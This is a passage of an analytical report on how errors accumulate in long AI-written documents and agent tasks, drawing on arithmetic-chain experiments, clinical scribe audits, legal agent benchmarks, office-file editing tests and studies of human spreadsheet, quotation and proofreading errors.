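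A falling hazard improves the agent's chances on long tasks but makes it less reliable on short ones, which matters for high-stakes work. With the same two-hour horizon and κ at 0.7, its chance of completing an eight-hour task rises from 6% to 16%. But the longest task it can complete 99% of the time shrinks from about 1.7 minutes to 17 seconds, because more of the risk comes at the start.

Zhao argues that the curves cannot show a falling hazard. Suppose that half of all tasks have a 1% chance of failure at each step and the other half have a 10% chance. The average risk at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, most of the hard tasks have failed, so the average risk among the remaining tasks is 2.2%, although the risk in each task has stayed the same. Zhao proves that any curve of the kind METR fits, if it is shallow enough to suggest a falling hazard, is equally compatible with a constant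 or even rising hazard in every task, provided that tasks differ enough in difficulty. Ord had noted in 2025 that averaging over different tasks could make the hazard appear to fall.

Tasks seem to differ a lot. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's repeated runs in which the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of the sets. Under independence, the figure would have been about 60%. Zhao's own analysis of these runs shows no clear case of a falling hazard, and it suggests a rising one for several leading models. However, that result depends on the assumption that the first part of a long task is as hard as the same work would be as a separate short task.

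### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic. A model receives a starting number and two lists, multiplies the number by the first entry in one list, adds the first entry in the other, and repeats this with the next entries. Each 48-step chain began with the same 24 steps as a 24-step chain. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 when the task continued to step 48.

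Three more experiments with new chains gave the same result, including one with a second open model, gpt-oss-20b. That model's success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when there were 96 steps in total. Some of its 96-step runs gave no readable answer and counted as failures, but the gap would still be at least 22.8 points if all of those had been correct.

The longer lists in the prompt caused most of the effect in Qwen3-8B and about half of it in gpt-oss-20b. For Qwen3-8B, they added only 144 tokens, much less than a page of text. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a chain as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to about that of a short task.

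The effect on the chance of an error-free result can be very large. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 87% of 24-step runs, so the independence formula predicts that 76% of 48-step runs will be entirely right. Zhao's figures for the first experiment imply that at most 22% were. The first 24 steps were harder in the longer runs than in the shorter ones, and the last 24 were harder still.

These results come from small models doing artificial sums, so the effect may differ in size for frontier models drafting reports. But the comparison is unusually clean because the steps are identical at both lengths. GPT-4o's long biographies were less accurate than its short ones, possibly because it ran out of facts it could reliably recall, but that cannot explain a lower success rate on the same sums.

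### When one error leads to another

Errors can also spread within a single answer. Amit and colleagues found this by altering the earlier parts of answers in a task where a model writes the complement of a DNA sequence, replacing A with T, C with G and vice versa. Each letter of the answer depends only on the matching letter in the input, so there is no logical reason for a mistake in one letter to lead to a mistake in the next.

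The share of errors in the whole answer so far affected the next letter about twice as much as the share in the last ten letters. Adding errors lowered accuracy more than correcting them raised it. The first 67 letters accounted for 95% of the drop in accuracy that came from length alone.

Only about half of the later parts of unaltered answers were right when 15% of the earlier parts were wrong, across the benchmark's six main tasks. This is weaker evidence that errors cause other errors, because a difficult problem can produce mistakes throughout an answer. The scoring also compares answers with the solution position by position, so a model that skips one letter can lose credit for every letter after it.

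The DNA task is an extreme case, because models got only 37.8% of it right on average and few documents require hundreds of nearly identical operations in a row. In the 2025 biography experiment by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, a false opening sentence barely affected the accuracy of later facts. Working through a long table of figures may be more like the DNA task, and writing a company profile may be more like writing the biographies.

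As with chained steps, an error that leads to others in the same document makes that document worse but doesn't increase the number of flawed documents. If the average error rate includes those additional errors, the formula will predict too many flawed documents.

### Do a few words carry most of the risk?

Some critics of language models apply the formula to every token, which implies that a long report is almost never entirely right. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made an argument of this kind in 2023. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues reply in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) that most tokens carry little risk of error, because grammar and the preceding text almost determine them. The risk lies mainly in a few key tokens, such as those that state a fact or settle which person a pronoun refers to.

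Arbuzov and colleagues calculate the chance that a text has no errors as (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k), where k of the n tokens are key tokens, e_key is the error rate for those tokens and e_non is the much lower rate for the rest. If a 1,000-token text has 90 key tokens with a 1% error rate and the other tokens are always right, it has a 60% chance of containing an error. If all 1,000 tokens had a 1% error rate, an error would be practically certain. They also suggest that k grows more slowly than the text, as in *The Architecture of Errors*, or even stops growing.

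They are right that nobody should multiply a per-token error rate by the length of a document, but their evidence for the stronger claim is indirect. They rely on a finding that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. That finding identifies which tokens need context, not where errors occur. They also acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

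The number of key tokens is also unlikely to level off in the documents where errors matter most. An essay may have a few central decisions and a lot of elaboration, but each citation in a court filing and each dose in a medication list is a separate decision. Doubling the length of such a document roughly doubles the number of facts that can be wrong.

Arbuzov and colleagues add that a model often makes different errors across attempts at a problem, so a majority vote over several attempts can remove many of them. Voting works less well when the model lacks the relevant knowledge, because it then repeats the same error. The unanimous runs in METR's data suggest that repeated failure on the same task is common.

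### Which way each departure moves the risk

The evidence supports some departures from independence much better than others, and they push the chance of a flawed document in different directions.

| Departure from independence | Strength of the evidence | Chance of at least one error, compared with the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Some documents or tasks are much harder than others | Strong for agent tasks; OpenAI's figures for answers fit but do not prove it | Lower, if p is the average rate over all documents |
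| The same items become harder in a longer job | Strong in controlled tests on artificial tasks; size unknown for real documents | Higher, if p comes from short tests |
| Earlier errors cause later ones | Strong for long mechanical answers, weak for biographies | Lower, if p includes the later errors; otherwise unchanged |
| Errors concentrate at a few key tokens | Plausible, but not measured directly | Much lower than a per-token calculation; little change if p is already per claim |
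| The hazard falls as a task goes on | Not established | Lower for long tasks, if true |

Error clustering and the effect of length can operate together. For a 200-item document with a 1% error rate measured in a short test, the formula predicts an 87% chance of at least one error. If errors cluster with a correlation of 0.05, the beta-binomial model reduces this to 37.5%. If the greater length also raises the error rate to 1.5%, the chance rises to about 51%. The formula overestimates the risk in this example, but it greatly underestimated the risk in Zhao's 48-step chains. A short test cannot show which case a real document resembles, because the effect of length appears only in full-length work.

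## How often do AI-written professional documents contain serious errors?

Researchers have counted errors in full-length clinical notes, legal documents and office files. Nearly all these counts come from uncorrected drafts, so they don't measure how many errors remain after review.

### Invented and missing content in clinical notes

An AI scribe is software that drafts a clinician's note from a recorded consultation. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, tested how well a June 2023 version of GPT-4 drafts such notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with 25 notes each, mostly to compare prompts. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They called an error major if leaving it uncorrected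 could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript didn't support, and 84 of these errors were major. The doctors also marked 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) as relevant but missing from the note, and 286 of these omissions were major. Unsupported statements were more likely to be major than omissions were (44% against 17%), but there were more than three times as many major omissions. The omission rate looks lower than it should because its denominator includes every sentence of the conversation, even those that didn't belong in the note.

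Results from the same model varied widely around these averages. When Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 list the facts in the transcript before writing, a step meant to make the notes more precise, 25 notes contained 25 major inventions and 47 major omissions. With their best prompt for structured records, 25 notes contained two major inventions and no major omissions. That result probably overstates the model's accuracy, because they had refined the prompts on the same kind of consultation. A sample of 25 notes is also too small to distinguish a failure rate of 2% from one of 20%. All of the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes such notes.

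Access to reference information can matter as much as the prompt. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (2026), a model commenting on 213 prescriptions invented details, such as a drug interaction or a dosing rule, for 19.7% of them. When it was also given drug information, it did so for 4.7%.

### From sentences to notes

Asgari and colleagues found inventions in 1.47% of the sentences in GPT-4's notes, which averaged 29 sentences. If errors were independent, 35% of notes would contain at least one invention and 17% would contain a major one. Including major omissions, 56% of notes would contain a major error. The difference between rates per sentence and rates per note is easy to miss when comparing studies. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a reporting checklist for medical summaries, reports that published hallucination rates range from 1.47%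 to 61.6%. The lower figure matches Asgari and colleagues' rate per sentence rather than per note.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured the share of notes containing errors, using the mock consultations from Asgari and colleagues along with other collections. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and collected 565 uncorrected notes. Claude Opus 5 searched every note for errors in twelve passes. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each candidate error that seemed important, and a third model decided when they disagreed. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of all notes, and in 43.4% of notes from the collection Asgari and colleagues had used.

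The 43.4% lies between the estimates of 17% and 56%, but the software, reviewers and definition of an error all differ, so this doesn't confirm the formula. Fox and colleagues' counts allow a better test. Their 618 surviving findings average 1.09 per note. If errors were independent, about two thirds of notes would contain at least one, which is twice the observed share. However, the twelve passes often reported the same error more than once. Depending on how one merges the repeats, there were between about 265 and 529 distinct errors, which lowers the prediction to between 37% and 61%. The errors do seem to cluster, but double counting exaggerates the clustering.

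Many of these errors were serious. Fox and colleagues graded 476 of 617 findings as critical, meaning they would plausibly change clinical action or safety. That share is high partly because their filters had already removed most trivial errors. One note recorded half the dose of paracetamol the clinician had prescribed. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. That error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Two of the three products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

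Some errors may be less common in clinics. The scribes had no patient record to draw on, so they sometimes invented a name or sex that a hospital's system would have supplied. If invented identities and dates are not counted, the share of notes with an error falls from 31.3% to 24.8%.

### How strict the reviewer is

The share of flawed notes depends heavily on what reviewers count as an error. Fox and colleagues reviewed a fifth of their notes again, this time telling the model to keep more of the candidate errors. The share it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, though the model and the evidence were the same. Depending on which standard they used, between 28% and 97% of the notes contained at least one error.

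Clinicians' judgements suggest that 31.3% is a low count. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 findings and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12, but they also judged all 13 rejected candidates they saw to be real errors. Clinicians may tend to accept any error someone points out, so this doesn't prove that the lenient count is right.

Physicians who rate their own notes report far fewer serious errors. In Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe in July and August 2024 and assessed 356 of its drafts. They had some concern about 32% of the drafts, but 5.3% contained an error they rated 4 or 5 on a 0–5 scale, meaning a risk of serious or imminent harm.

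The severity scale explains part of the difference from Fox and colleagues' result. The physicians gave a 3 to a false statement that a patient was taking methadone, which Asgari and colleagues would probably have called major. If errors rated 3 also counted as serious, the share of seriously flawed drafts could be as much as 15%. The physicians also relied on memory, typically about four hours after the visit, whereas Fox and colleagues' models had the full transcript. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study with a similar gap, in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes and clinicians working without aids found them in 6.2%.

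Few studies use the same severity scale, but *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* (2026) applies Asgari and colleagues' definitions to summaries from a Japanese hospital. Ten of the 19 inventions (53%) were major, close to the 44% for GPT-4. Other researchers measure errors by clinical element or data field instead of by sentence or note. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (2025) reports that five scribes omitted or garbled 26.3% of the key clinical elements in simulated visits. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026), a scribe with video got only 2% of the data points in medication histories wrong, but one error was recording no known allergies for a patient allergic to prawns.

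The table shows how much the unit and the severity threshold vary. All the figures describe drafts before correction.

| Source | System | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4, June 2023 version | Sentence in a note with a major invention | 0.65% |
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4, June 2023 version | Transcript sentence whose omission is major | 0.58% |
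| Taylor and colleagues | One scribe, summer 2024 | Note with an error its physician rates 4 or 5 | 5.3% |
| Fox and colleagues | Three scribes, June and August 2026 | Note with an error that survives review by AI models | 31.3% |
| *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* | Five scribes, published 2025 | Key clinical element missing or wrong | 26.3% |
| *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* | One scribe with video, published 2026 | Data point missing or wrong | 2% |

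### Legal work that meets every requirement

Early studies of legal AI measured how often individual answers contained errors. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford found that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. In current tests, the AI must produce a complete piece of legal work.

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, released the Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in which an AI agent receives a short instruction and a folder of files. In one task, a client wants to buy a software company, and the agent must write a memo on which of the company's contracts a change of ownership would affect. The rubric for this task has 57 pass-or-fail criteria covering nine issues hidden in the files.

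The benchmark uses all-pass grading, so work passes only if it meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete", because a missed risk could change the price or surface after the deal closes.

Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports results from 19 November 2026 on 120 private Harvey tasks. Two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade each uncorrected submission. The last column of the table applies the independence formula with 60 criteria per task, the average in the public set.

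| Model | Criteria met | Tasks with every criterion met | Prediction if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% | 10% |
| Wonder Full | 96.1% | 23.3% | 9% |
| Qwen 4 Max | 95.7% | 21.3% | 7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 16.3% | 4% |

The best model meets 96% of the criteria but meets every criterion in only about one task in four. That share is still well above the prediction, which suggests that failures cluster in the harder tasks, although variation in the number of criteria per task would also raise it. With only 120 tasks, each all-pass rate has a standard error of roughly four percentage points, so the order of the top few models means little.

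A task can fail without containing a dangerous error, because all-pass grading treats formatting choices the same as deadlines, dollar amounts and conclusions. It also magnifies grading mistakes. If judges wrongly failed 1% of the criteria that a memo met, a flawless memo with 60 criteria would fail 45% of the time. Harvey has already had to remove 17 criteria from the private set because no submission could have met them.

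Most criteria describe something the document should contain, so a model can meet them and still add false statements. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a separate run on Harvey's private tasks, therefore also checks each document against its source files. It gives no credit to a document with even one material hallucination, meaning a false statement that would mislead a reader on a substantive point.

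This changes the ranking. Among the top 15 entries in December 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met the most criteria, 96.0%, but it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored 8.9%. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 met 94.4% of the criteria and ranked first with a score of 20.8%. It averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task, so at least 97% of its documents had none. Nearly all its failures are therefore unmet requirements, which a lawyer who checks only the statements in the document could easily miss.

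Results also depend on who runs the test. Wonder Full completed 23.3% of tasks in Vals AI's run but scored 13.1% in Artificial Analysis's run, which used different judges and software and added the hallucination check. Kimi K3 scored 12.9% in Vals AI's run and 14.9% in Mercor's *Harvey LAB*.

The scores also go out of date within months. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (July 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 led with 14.2% and that 13 of the 28 models completed no tasks. Both Vals AI and Artificial Analysis have since changed their tests, so the rise to 27.1% doesn't measure progress exactly. Clinical studies can lag much further behind. The version of GPT-4 that Asgari and colleagues used was almost two years old when their paper came out.

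### Small changes that spoil an office file

An AI agent that edits a spreadsheet or contract can make the requested change correctly and damage something else. Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, test for this with OfficeEditBench, a set of 170 editing tasks for spreadsheets, presentations and text documents. Their programs check that the agent made every required change and left protected content alone. They tested three products, WorkBuddy, Doubao and OpenAI's Codex, and the results are as of 26 September 2026. Nobody corrected the files, though some results come from repeated attempts.

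| Difficulty | Tasks | Codex's average score out of 100 | Tasks in which Codex passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 98.4 | 84% |
| Medium | 70 | 89.0 | 63% |
| Hard | 50 | 51.3 | 0% |

On the easy tasks, Codex made every requested change but failed eight spreadsheets, scoring 90 on each, in which a hidden worksheet had become visible. That may be harmless, or it may show a client something they were not supposed to see. WorkBuddy had the same average as Codex on the 20 easy spreadsheets, 96, but failed only one, badly. An office that wants as many files as possible to pass would prefer WorkBuddy's result, while one that can easily hide a worksheet again might prefer Codex's.

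Some failures on the medium tasks would matter more. WorkBuddy changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance but dropped the condition that the supplier must first send a valid invoice. In another file, it apparently replaced a formula for an average with its current result. The number was correct at the time but would not update if someone changed the data.

None of the three products passed any of the hard tasks, which require the agent to carry approved changes through a spreadsheet, a presentation and a text document. Some of the 150 results may still have been useful, because Wu and Wu did not grade the severity of errors or have people judge the files, and they found that their checks had marked correct work as wrong. One check rejected a chart because its figure was more precise than the rounded figure in the answer key. The 50 tasks also share only four sets of source files,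 so the results are weak evidence of how often such edits fail in offices generally.

### Errors in released documents

Researchers rarely audit the documents that professionals release. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, a randomised trial of two scribes across about 48,000 visits, relied on a survey in which clinicians said they noticed clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally". In *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026), a survey of British general practitioners, 44% of 141 scribe users said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About 41% corrected nearly all of it, and 16% corrected a tenth or less. These answers cover only the errors that clinicians noticed.

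Counts from released documents usually lack a denominator, so they can't show how often serious errors occur. GPTZero's findings about KPMG's customer service study cover only one report. Lists of court filings with invented cases include many documents, but nobody knows how many other filings lawyers wrote with AI.

Taylor and colleagues had editing data for 960 clinical notes, and physicians left 14.9% of them unchanged. If those notes were as likely as the others to contain a serious error, their figures imply that roughly 0.8% of all notes entered the record with a serious error and no edits. Physicians may have left those notes alone because they were correct, which would lower the estimate. But the estimate leaves out serious errors that remained in edited notes, and the median change across the 960 notes was only 9% of the words.

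## How many errors do people make, and how many do they catch?

People also release documents with errors, and their error rates are the obvious comparison for AI drafts. Researchers know most about programs and spreadsheets, because a line of code or a formula is easy to count and usually has a right answer. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) compiles results for both. In four large sets of industrial code inspections, about 10,000 inspections in all, reviewers found between 1.9 and 3.7 errors per 100 lines. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone built spreadsheets, and on average 3.9% of their cells were wrong.

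These rates are for finished work that nobody had yet tested thoroughly. The figures for code exclude any errors the inspectors missed, but the laboratory figure should be nearly complete because the experimenters knew the correct answers. Panko sees both as examples of a general pattern in which people make errors in 1% to 5% of simple but nontrivial mental tasks, such as writing or calculating.

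### Why most large spreadsheets contain an error

Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, applies the independence formula to a spreadsheet's root formulas, meaning the ones somebody wrote rather than copied. (His text misstates the independence formula, but his table uses it correctly.) At an error rate of 2%, a spreadsheet with 10 root formulas has an 18% chance of containing an error, and one with 100 has an 87% chance. At the laboratory average of 3.9%, the chance for 100 root formulas is 98%. Company spreadsheets can easily have that many. One survey that Panko cites found 65,806 spreadsheets on two organisations' servers, with an average of more than 4,000 formulas each. If only one formula in 40 were a root formula, the average file would have more than 100 of them.

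An experiment listed in *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) allows a rough test of this arithmetic. Students working alone got 4.6% of cells wrong, and 86% of their spreadsheets contained an error. For teams of three, the figures were 1.0% and 27%. At a 4.6% error rate, the formula gives 86% if a spreadsheet has about 42 cells. For the same size, it predicts 34% at a 1.0% error rate, which is close to the teams' 27%, although that figure represents only 4 of 15 spreadsheets.

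### The dispute over audits

Laboratory spreadsheets are small and mostly made by students. An earlier compilation by Panko covers spreadsheets in actual use. It reports errors in 94% of 88 files, and an average cell error rate of 5.2% in the 43 files where cell errors were counted. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, found serious weaknesses in these figures. Three of the seven sources are unpublished, and most of the seven give little or no information about what they counted as an error.

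One study supplied 30 of the 43 files behind the 5.2% average cell error rate. Its auditors raised "issues" about 6.9% of the unique formulas in financial models, but these were points to discuss with the developer and not necessarily errors. The auditors also reviewed early versions, which went through an average of six revisions before the models were complete. Without this study, the average cell error rate falls to 1.3%. The share of files with at least one error falls only from 94% to 91%, because even the lower rate makes an error very likely in a large file.

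Definitions of error also vary. In three large workbooks from one industrial firm, auditors found faults in 3% of cells, but only 0.4% of cells contained an error that produced a wrong number. Most of the other faults were risky practices. A common one is hard-coding, which means typing a number directly into a formula, where it gives the right result until the number needs to change. An audit of 19 spreadsheets in 1987 found major errors in 21% of them and faults of any kind in 74%. The British tax authority audited 273 small-business spreadsheets and reported errors in 11%, but it counted only errors that meant more tax was due.

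Powell, Lawson and Baker also audited 50 spreadsheets themselves and found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells, depending on the definition of an error (*Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, 2008). According to *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009), the 1.8% rate covers 270,722 formulas, and each mistake affected about ten cells on average. That makes roughly 480 separate mistakes, so the error rate drops to 0.18% if each mistake counts once, however many cells it affected.

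Panko replies that these auditors must have missed many errors. They spent an average of 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet, whereas the audits that found rates of 1.2% to 2.5% took about a week per file. Powell and colleagues concede that they sometimes accepted a suspicious formula because they couldn't ask its developer about it. The choice of files could bias the results in either direction, because a company might pay for an audit of the models it trusts least or of important models it has built with special care. A rate of 1% to 2% of formula cells is easier to defend than 5%, but it still excludes any errors the auditors missed.

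### How much the errors matter

In a second study, Powell and colleagues audited 25 spreadsheets from five organisations and discussed every suspected error with the developer. They confirmed 117 errors, of which 47 had no effect on any result, often because a formula referred to the wrong cell but that cell held the same value as the right one. Of the 66 errors whose effect they could express as a percentage, 47 changed the result by less than 10% and four changed it by more than 100%. The largest error in dollar terms exceeded $100 million.

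The errors were also very unevenly spread. Nine of the 25 files had no errors, including all five from a small consulting company, while two files from another organisation contained 66 of the 117 errors. If the files were alike and errors were independent, an average of 4.7 errors per file would leave fewer than 1% of files without any. Some of this unevenness reflects differences in file size, which ranged from 2 to 135 sheets.

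How carefully people worked seemed to have little to do with the stakes. One of the best spreadsheets scheduled staff at a medical practice, where a mistake would at worst have given someone too many shifts. But a large financial firm calculated tax liabilities in the billions with spreadsheets that were hard to understand and prone to error.

### Quotations in medical journals

Published medical articles provide a baseline for errors in cited claims. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies in which researchers checked a total of 32,074 quotations against their sources. A quotation here means any claim an author attributes to a source, even in paraphrase. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong in some way and 8.0% contain a major error, meaning the source doesn't support the claim or the author seriously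 misrepresents the source.

In one minor error, an author wrote of 42 patients when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In one major error, an author claimed that immediate memory remains intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mention the syndrome. By comparison, GPTZero found no support in the source for 42% of the claims with traceable citations in KPMG's withdrawn report.

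These errors remained in published work, and the rate has not improved since the 1980s. If 8.0% of quotations contain a major error and errors are independent, an article with 30 quotations has a 92% chance of containing at least one major error. Baethge and Jergas planned to report the share of articles with at least one error, but too few studies gave it. The error rate also varies widely, and Baethge and Jergas would expect a new study to find between 5% and 46% of quotations wrong.

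The error rate also depends on whether errors are divided by the number of references or the number of quotations. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) put the total error rate at 25.4% across 28 studies. Some studies report only the number of references checked, although authors often cite the same reference several times. When Baethge and Jergas later adjusted for this, the estimate for the same 28 studies fell to 17.0%. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) also obtained a lower rate by dividing by quotations instead of references.

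### Dictated clinical notes

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 notes from two American health organisations through each stage of review. Software transcribed the physician's dictation, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the physician reviewed and signed the note. Zhou and colleagues compared every version with their own careful transcript of the recording. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change the note's interpretation and so affect the patient's care, including indirectly through billing or litigation.

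| Stage | Errors per 100 words | Notes with any error | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition draft | 7.4 | 96.3% | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist's edits | 0.4 | 58.1% | 14.7% |
| Signed by the physician | 0.3 | 42.4% | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists cut the number of errors by 94%. The physicians cut the remaining errors by only 29%, although they cut the clinically significant ones by about half. One signed note still told the patient to take oxycodone every four hours, when the physician had said every four hours as needed. Comparing the notes with the recording can't reveal anything the physician got wrong or forgot while dictating, so the signed notes probably had other errors.

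Signed notes averaged 1.5 errors each. If errors were independent, 78% of notes would contain at least one, but only 42.4% did. Clinically significant errors were much rarer. Under the same assumption, 9% of notes would contain at least one, and 7.8% did.

The article itself contains residual errors. It reports that 129 notes contained errors after the transcriptionists' edits, but its breakdown by type of note adds up to 126. One table lists 239 errors in office notes at that stage, while another lists 128.

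### How many errors do reviewers find?

People are much better at avoiding errors than at finding them. Even in proofreading, the share of errors they find depends on the type of error. In his 2008 summary, Panko reports that proofreaders find about 85% to 95% of misspellings that don't form a word, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of those that form a different word, such as "love" for "live".

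People miss more errors of meaning than of spelling or grammar. Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, gave 48 adults passages of about 350 words, each with eight errors of spelling, eight of grammar and eight of meaning. In one error of meaning, the passage described snow as "never" building up on a mountain where it was always building up. When the errors were unmarked, participants found and corrected 76% of spelling errors, 63% of grammar errors and 39% of meaning errors. Older adults did as well as young ones on spelling but worse on grammar and meaning. When Shafto marked the location of every error, overall accuracy rose from 59% to 83%, so the main difficulty was noticing the errors.

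These participants knew that the text contained errors, and about one word in 15 was wrong. Detection rates can be much lower for errors that people make naturally. *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed* tested readers on common misspellings from Danish school essays, most of which sound like the correct word. Readers noticed 21% to 43% of the misspellings, depending on the type.

Code reviewers examine a program line by line. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) describes an experiment in which people working alone found 23% of the planted errors and teams of three found 44%. Panko's summaries put the typical rate for a single reviewer at 40% to 60% in 2008 but at 20% to 40% in 2016. The 2016 summary puts the rate for teams in industry at 60% to 80%. To reach that rate, reviewers need to work slowly, at about 100 lines an hour for no more than an hour at a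 time.

Results for spreadsheets are somewhat better. In Panko's experiment, students searched alone for errors, then met in teams of three to pool their findings and search again. Individuals found 63% of the errors and teams found 83%. If three people each had a 63% chance of finding any given error, independently of one another, together they would find 95%. The teams fell short of that because some errors are hard for everybody. In another experiment, experienced developers searched a spreadsheet for 14 errors. Fewer than 10% of the developers found each of the three hardest errors, and none found all 14.

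Omissions are among the hardest errors to find. Panko roughly estimated in 2008 that people catch 85% to 99% of slips such as typing errors, 40% to 60% of wrong formulas, and about none of the faults in the overall model, including omissions.

Even a good review can leave a large document with a high chance of containing an error. Suppose a spreadsheet has 100 root formulas, each with an independent 3.9% chance of error, and reviewers correct every error they find. One reviewer who detects 63% of errors leaves a residual error rate of 1.4% and a 77% chance that at least one error remains. A team that detects 83% still leaves a 49% chance. Commercial software developers reduce error rates much further by testing repeatedly. Panko cites a fall from 2–5% of lines to 0.1–0.3%, but the testing takes at least a quarter of their development time.

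### Why writers miss their own errors

A writer who rereads a draft already knows what it is supposed to say, and can easily see the intended word instead of the one on the page. Panko attributes this to how perception works in general. The brain filters out most of what it treats as unimportant, including many errors, without any sign that it has done so.

*Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior* summarises conflicting evidence on whether familiarity alone makes people miss errors. In some experiments, people proofread a passage faster and more accurately if they had already read it. In another, they detected fewer errors as the text became more familiar. Typing out somebody else's passage helped people notice misspellings in it later, but writing their own essay from the information in it did not. Composing a text may therefore draw attention to its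 meaning and away from its wording.

Mistaken beliefs are a simpler cause. An accountant who thinks a tax rate is 20% when it is 25% will type 20%, reread it and see nothing wrong. Checking with a colleague or an official table of rates would help, but rereading more carefully wouldn't.

Writers also underestimate how likely they are to have made a mistake. In an experiment Panko described in 2000, students who had just built a spreadsheet gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that it contained an error, but 86% of the spreadsheets did. When the students later heard this result, well over half raised their hands to indicate that they thought they were among the 14% whose spreadsheets had no errors.

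### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two reviewers who work separately can estimate how many errors they have both missed. Suppose the first finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second found 10 of the first's 20 errors, which suggests that the second reviewer catches half of all errors. If so, the 15 errors are half of the total, and the document has 30. Together the reviewers found 25 different errors, so about 5 remain.

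This method is called capture-recapture, because ecologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. If the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ errors, with m in common, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

The estimate is imprecise when the numbers are small. If the two lists shared 12 errors instead of 10, the estimate would be about 2 remaining errors, and if they shared 8, it would be about 10.

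The formula assumes that the two reviewers find errors independently. This assumption fails when they tend to miss the same errors, as in the second and third rows of this table. In the third row, each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each easy error and a 20% chance of finding each hard one.

| Errors in the document | First reviewer finds | Second reviewer finds | In common | Estimated to remain | Actually remain |
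|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, all equally easy to find | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| The same 30, plus 10 that neither reviewer can see | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 20 easy and 20 hard | 20 | 20 | about 14 | about 3 | about 14 |

Both reviewers in the third row tend to find the easy errors, so their lists overlap a lot and they seem more thorough than they are. The estimate can also be too high if one reviewer concentrates on the figures and the other on the wording, because their lists will have little in common even if together they have found nearly every error. False alarms also inflate the estimate, because two reviewers are unlikely to raise the same one.

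In Zhou and colleagues' study, two annotators marked errors in 33 of the notes, with the correct transcript for comparison. Together they found 329 errors, but only 171 were on both lists. If each found about the same number, the formula gives a total of about 365, so both missed about 36. (The article also reports that each annotator missed 21.7% of the errors the other found, which doesn't fit these counts and would imply that both missed only about 16.) No similar estimate exists for spreadsheets in use because, as Panko points out, none of the audits had several inspectors examine a file separately and report their own lists.

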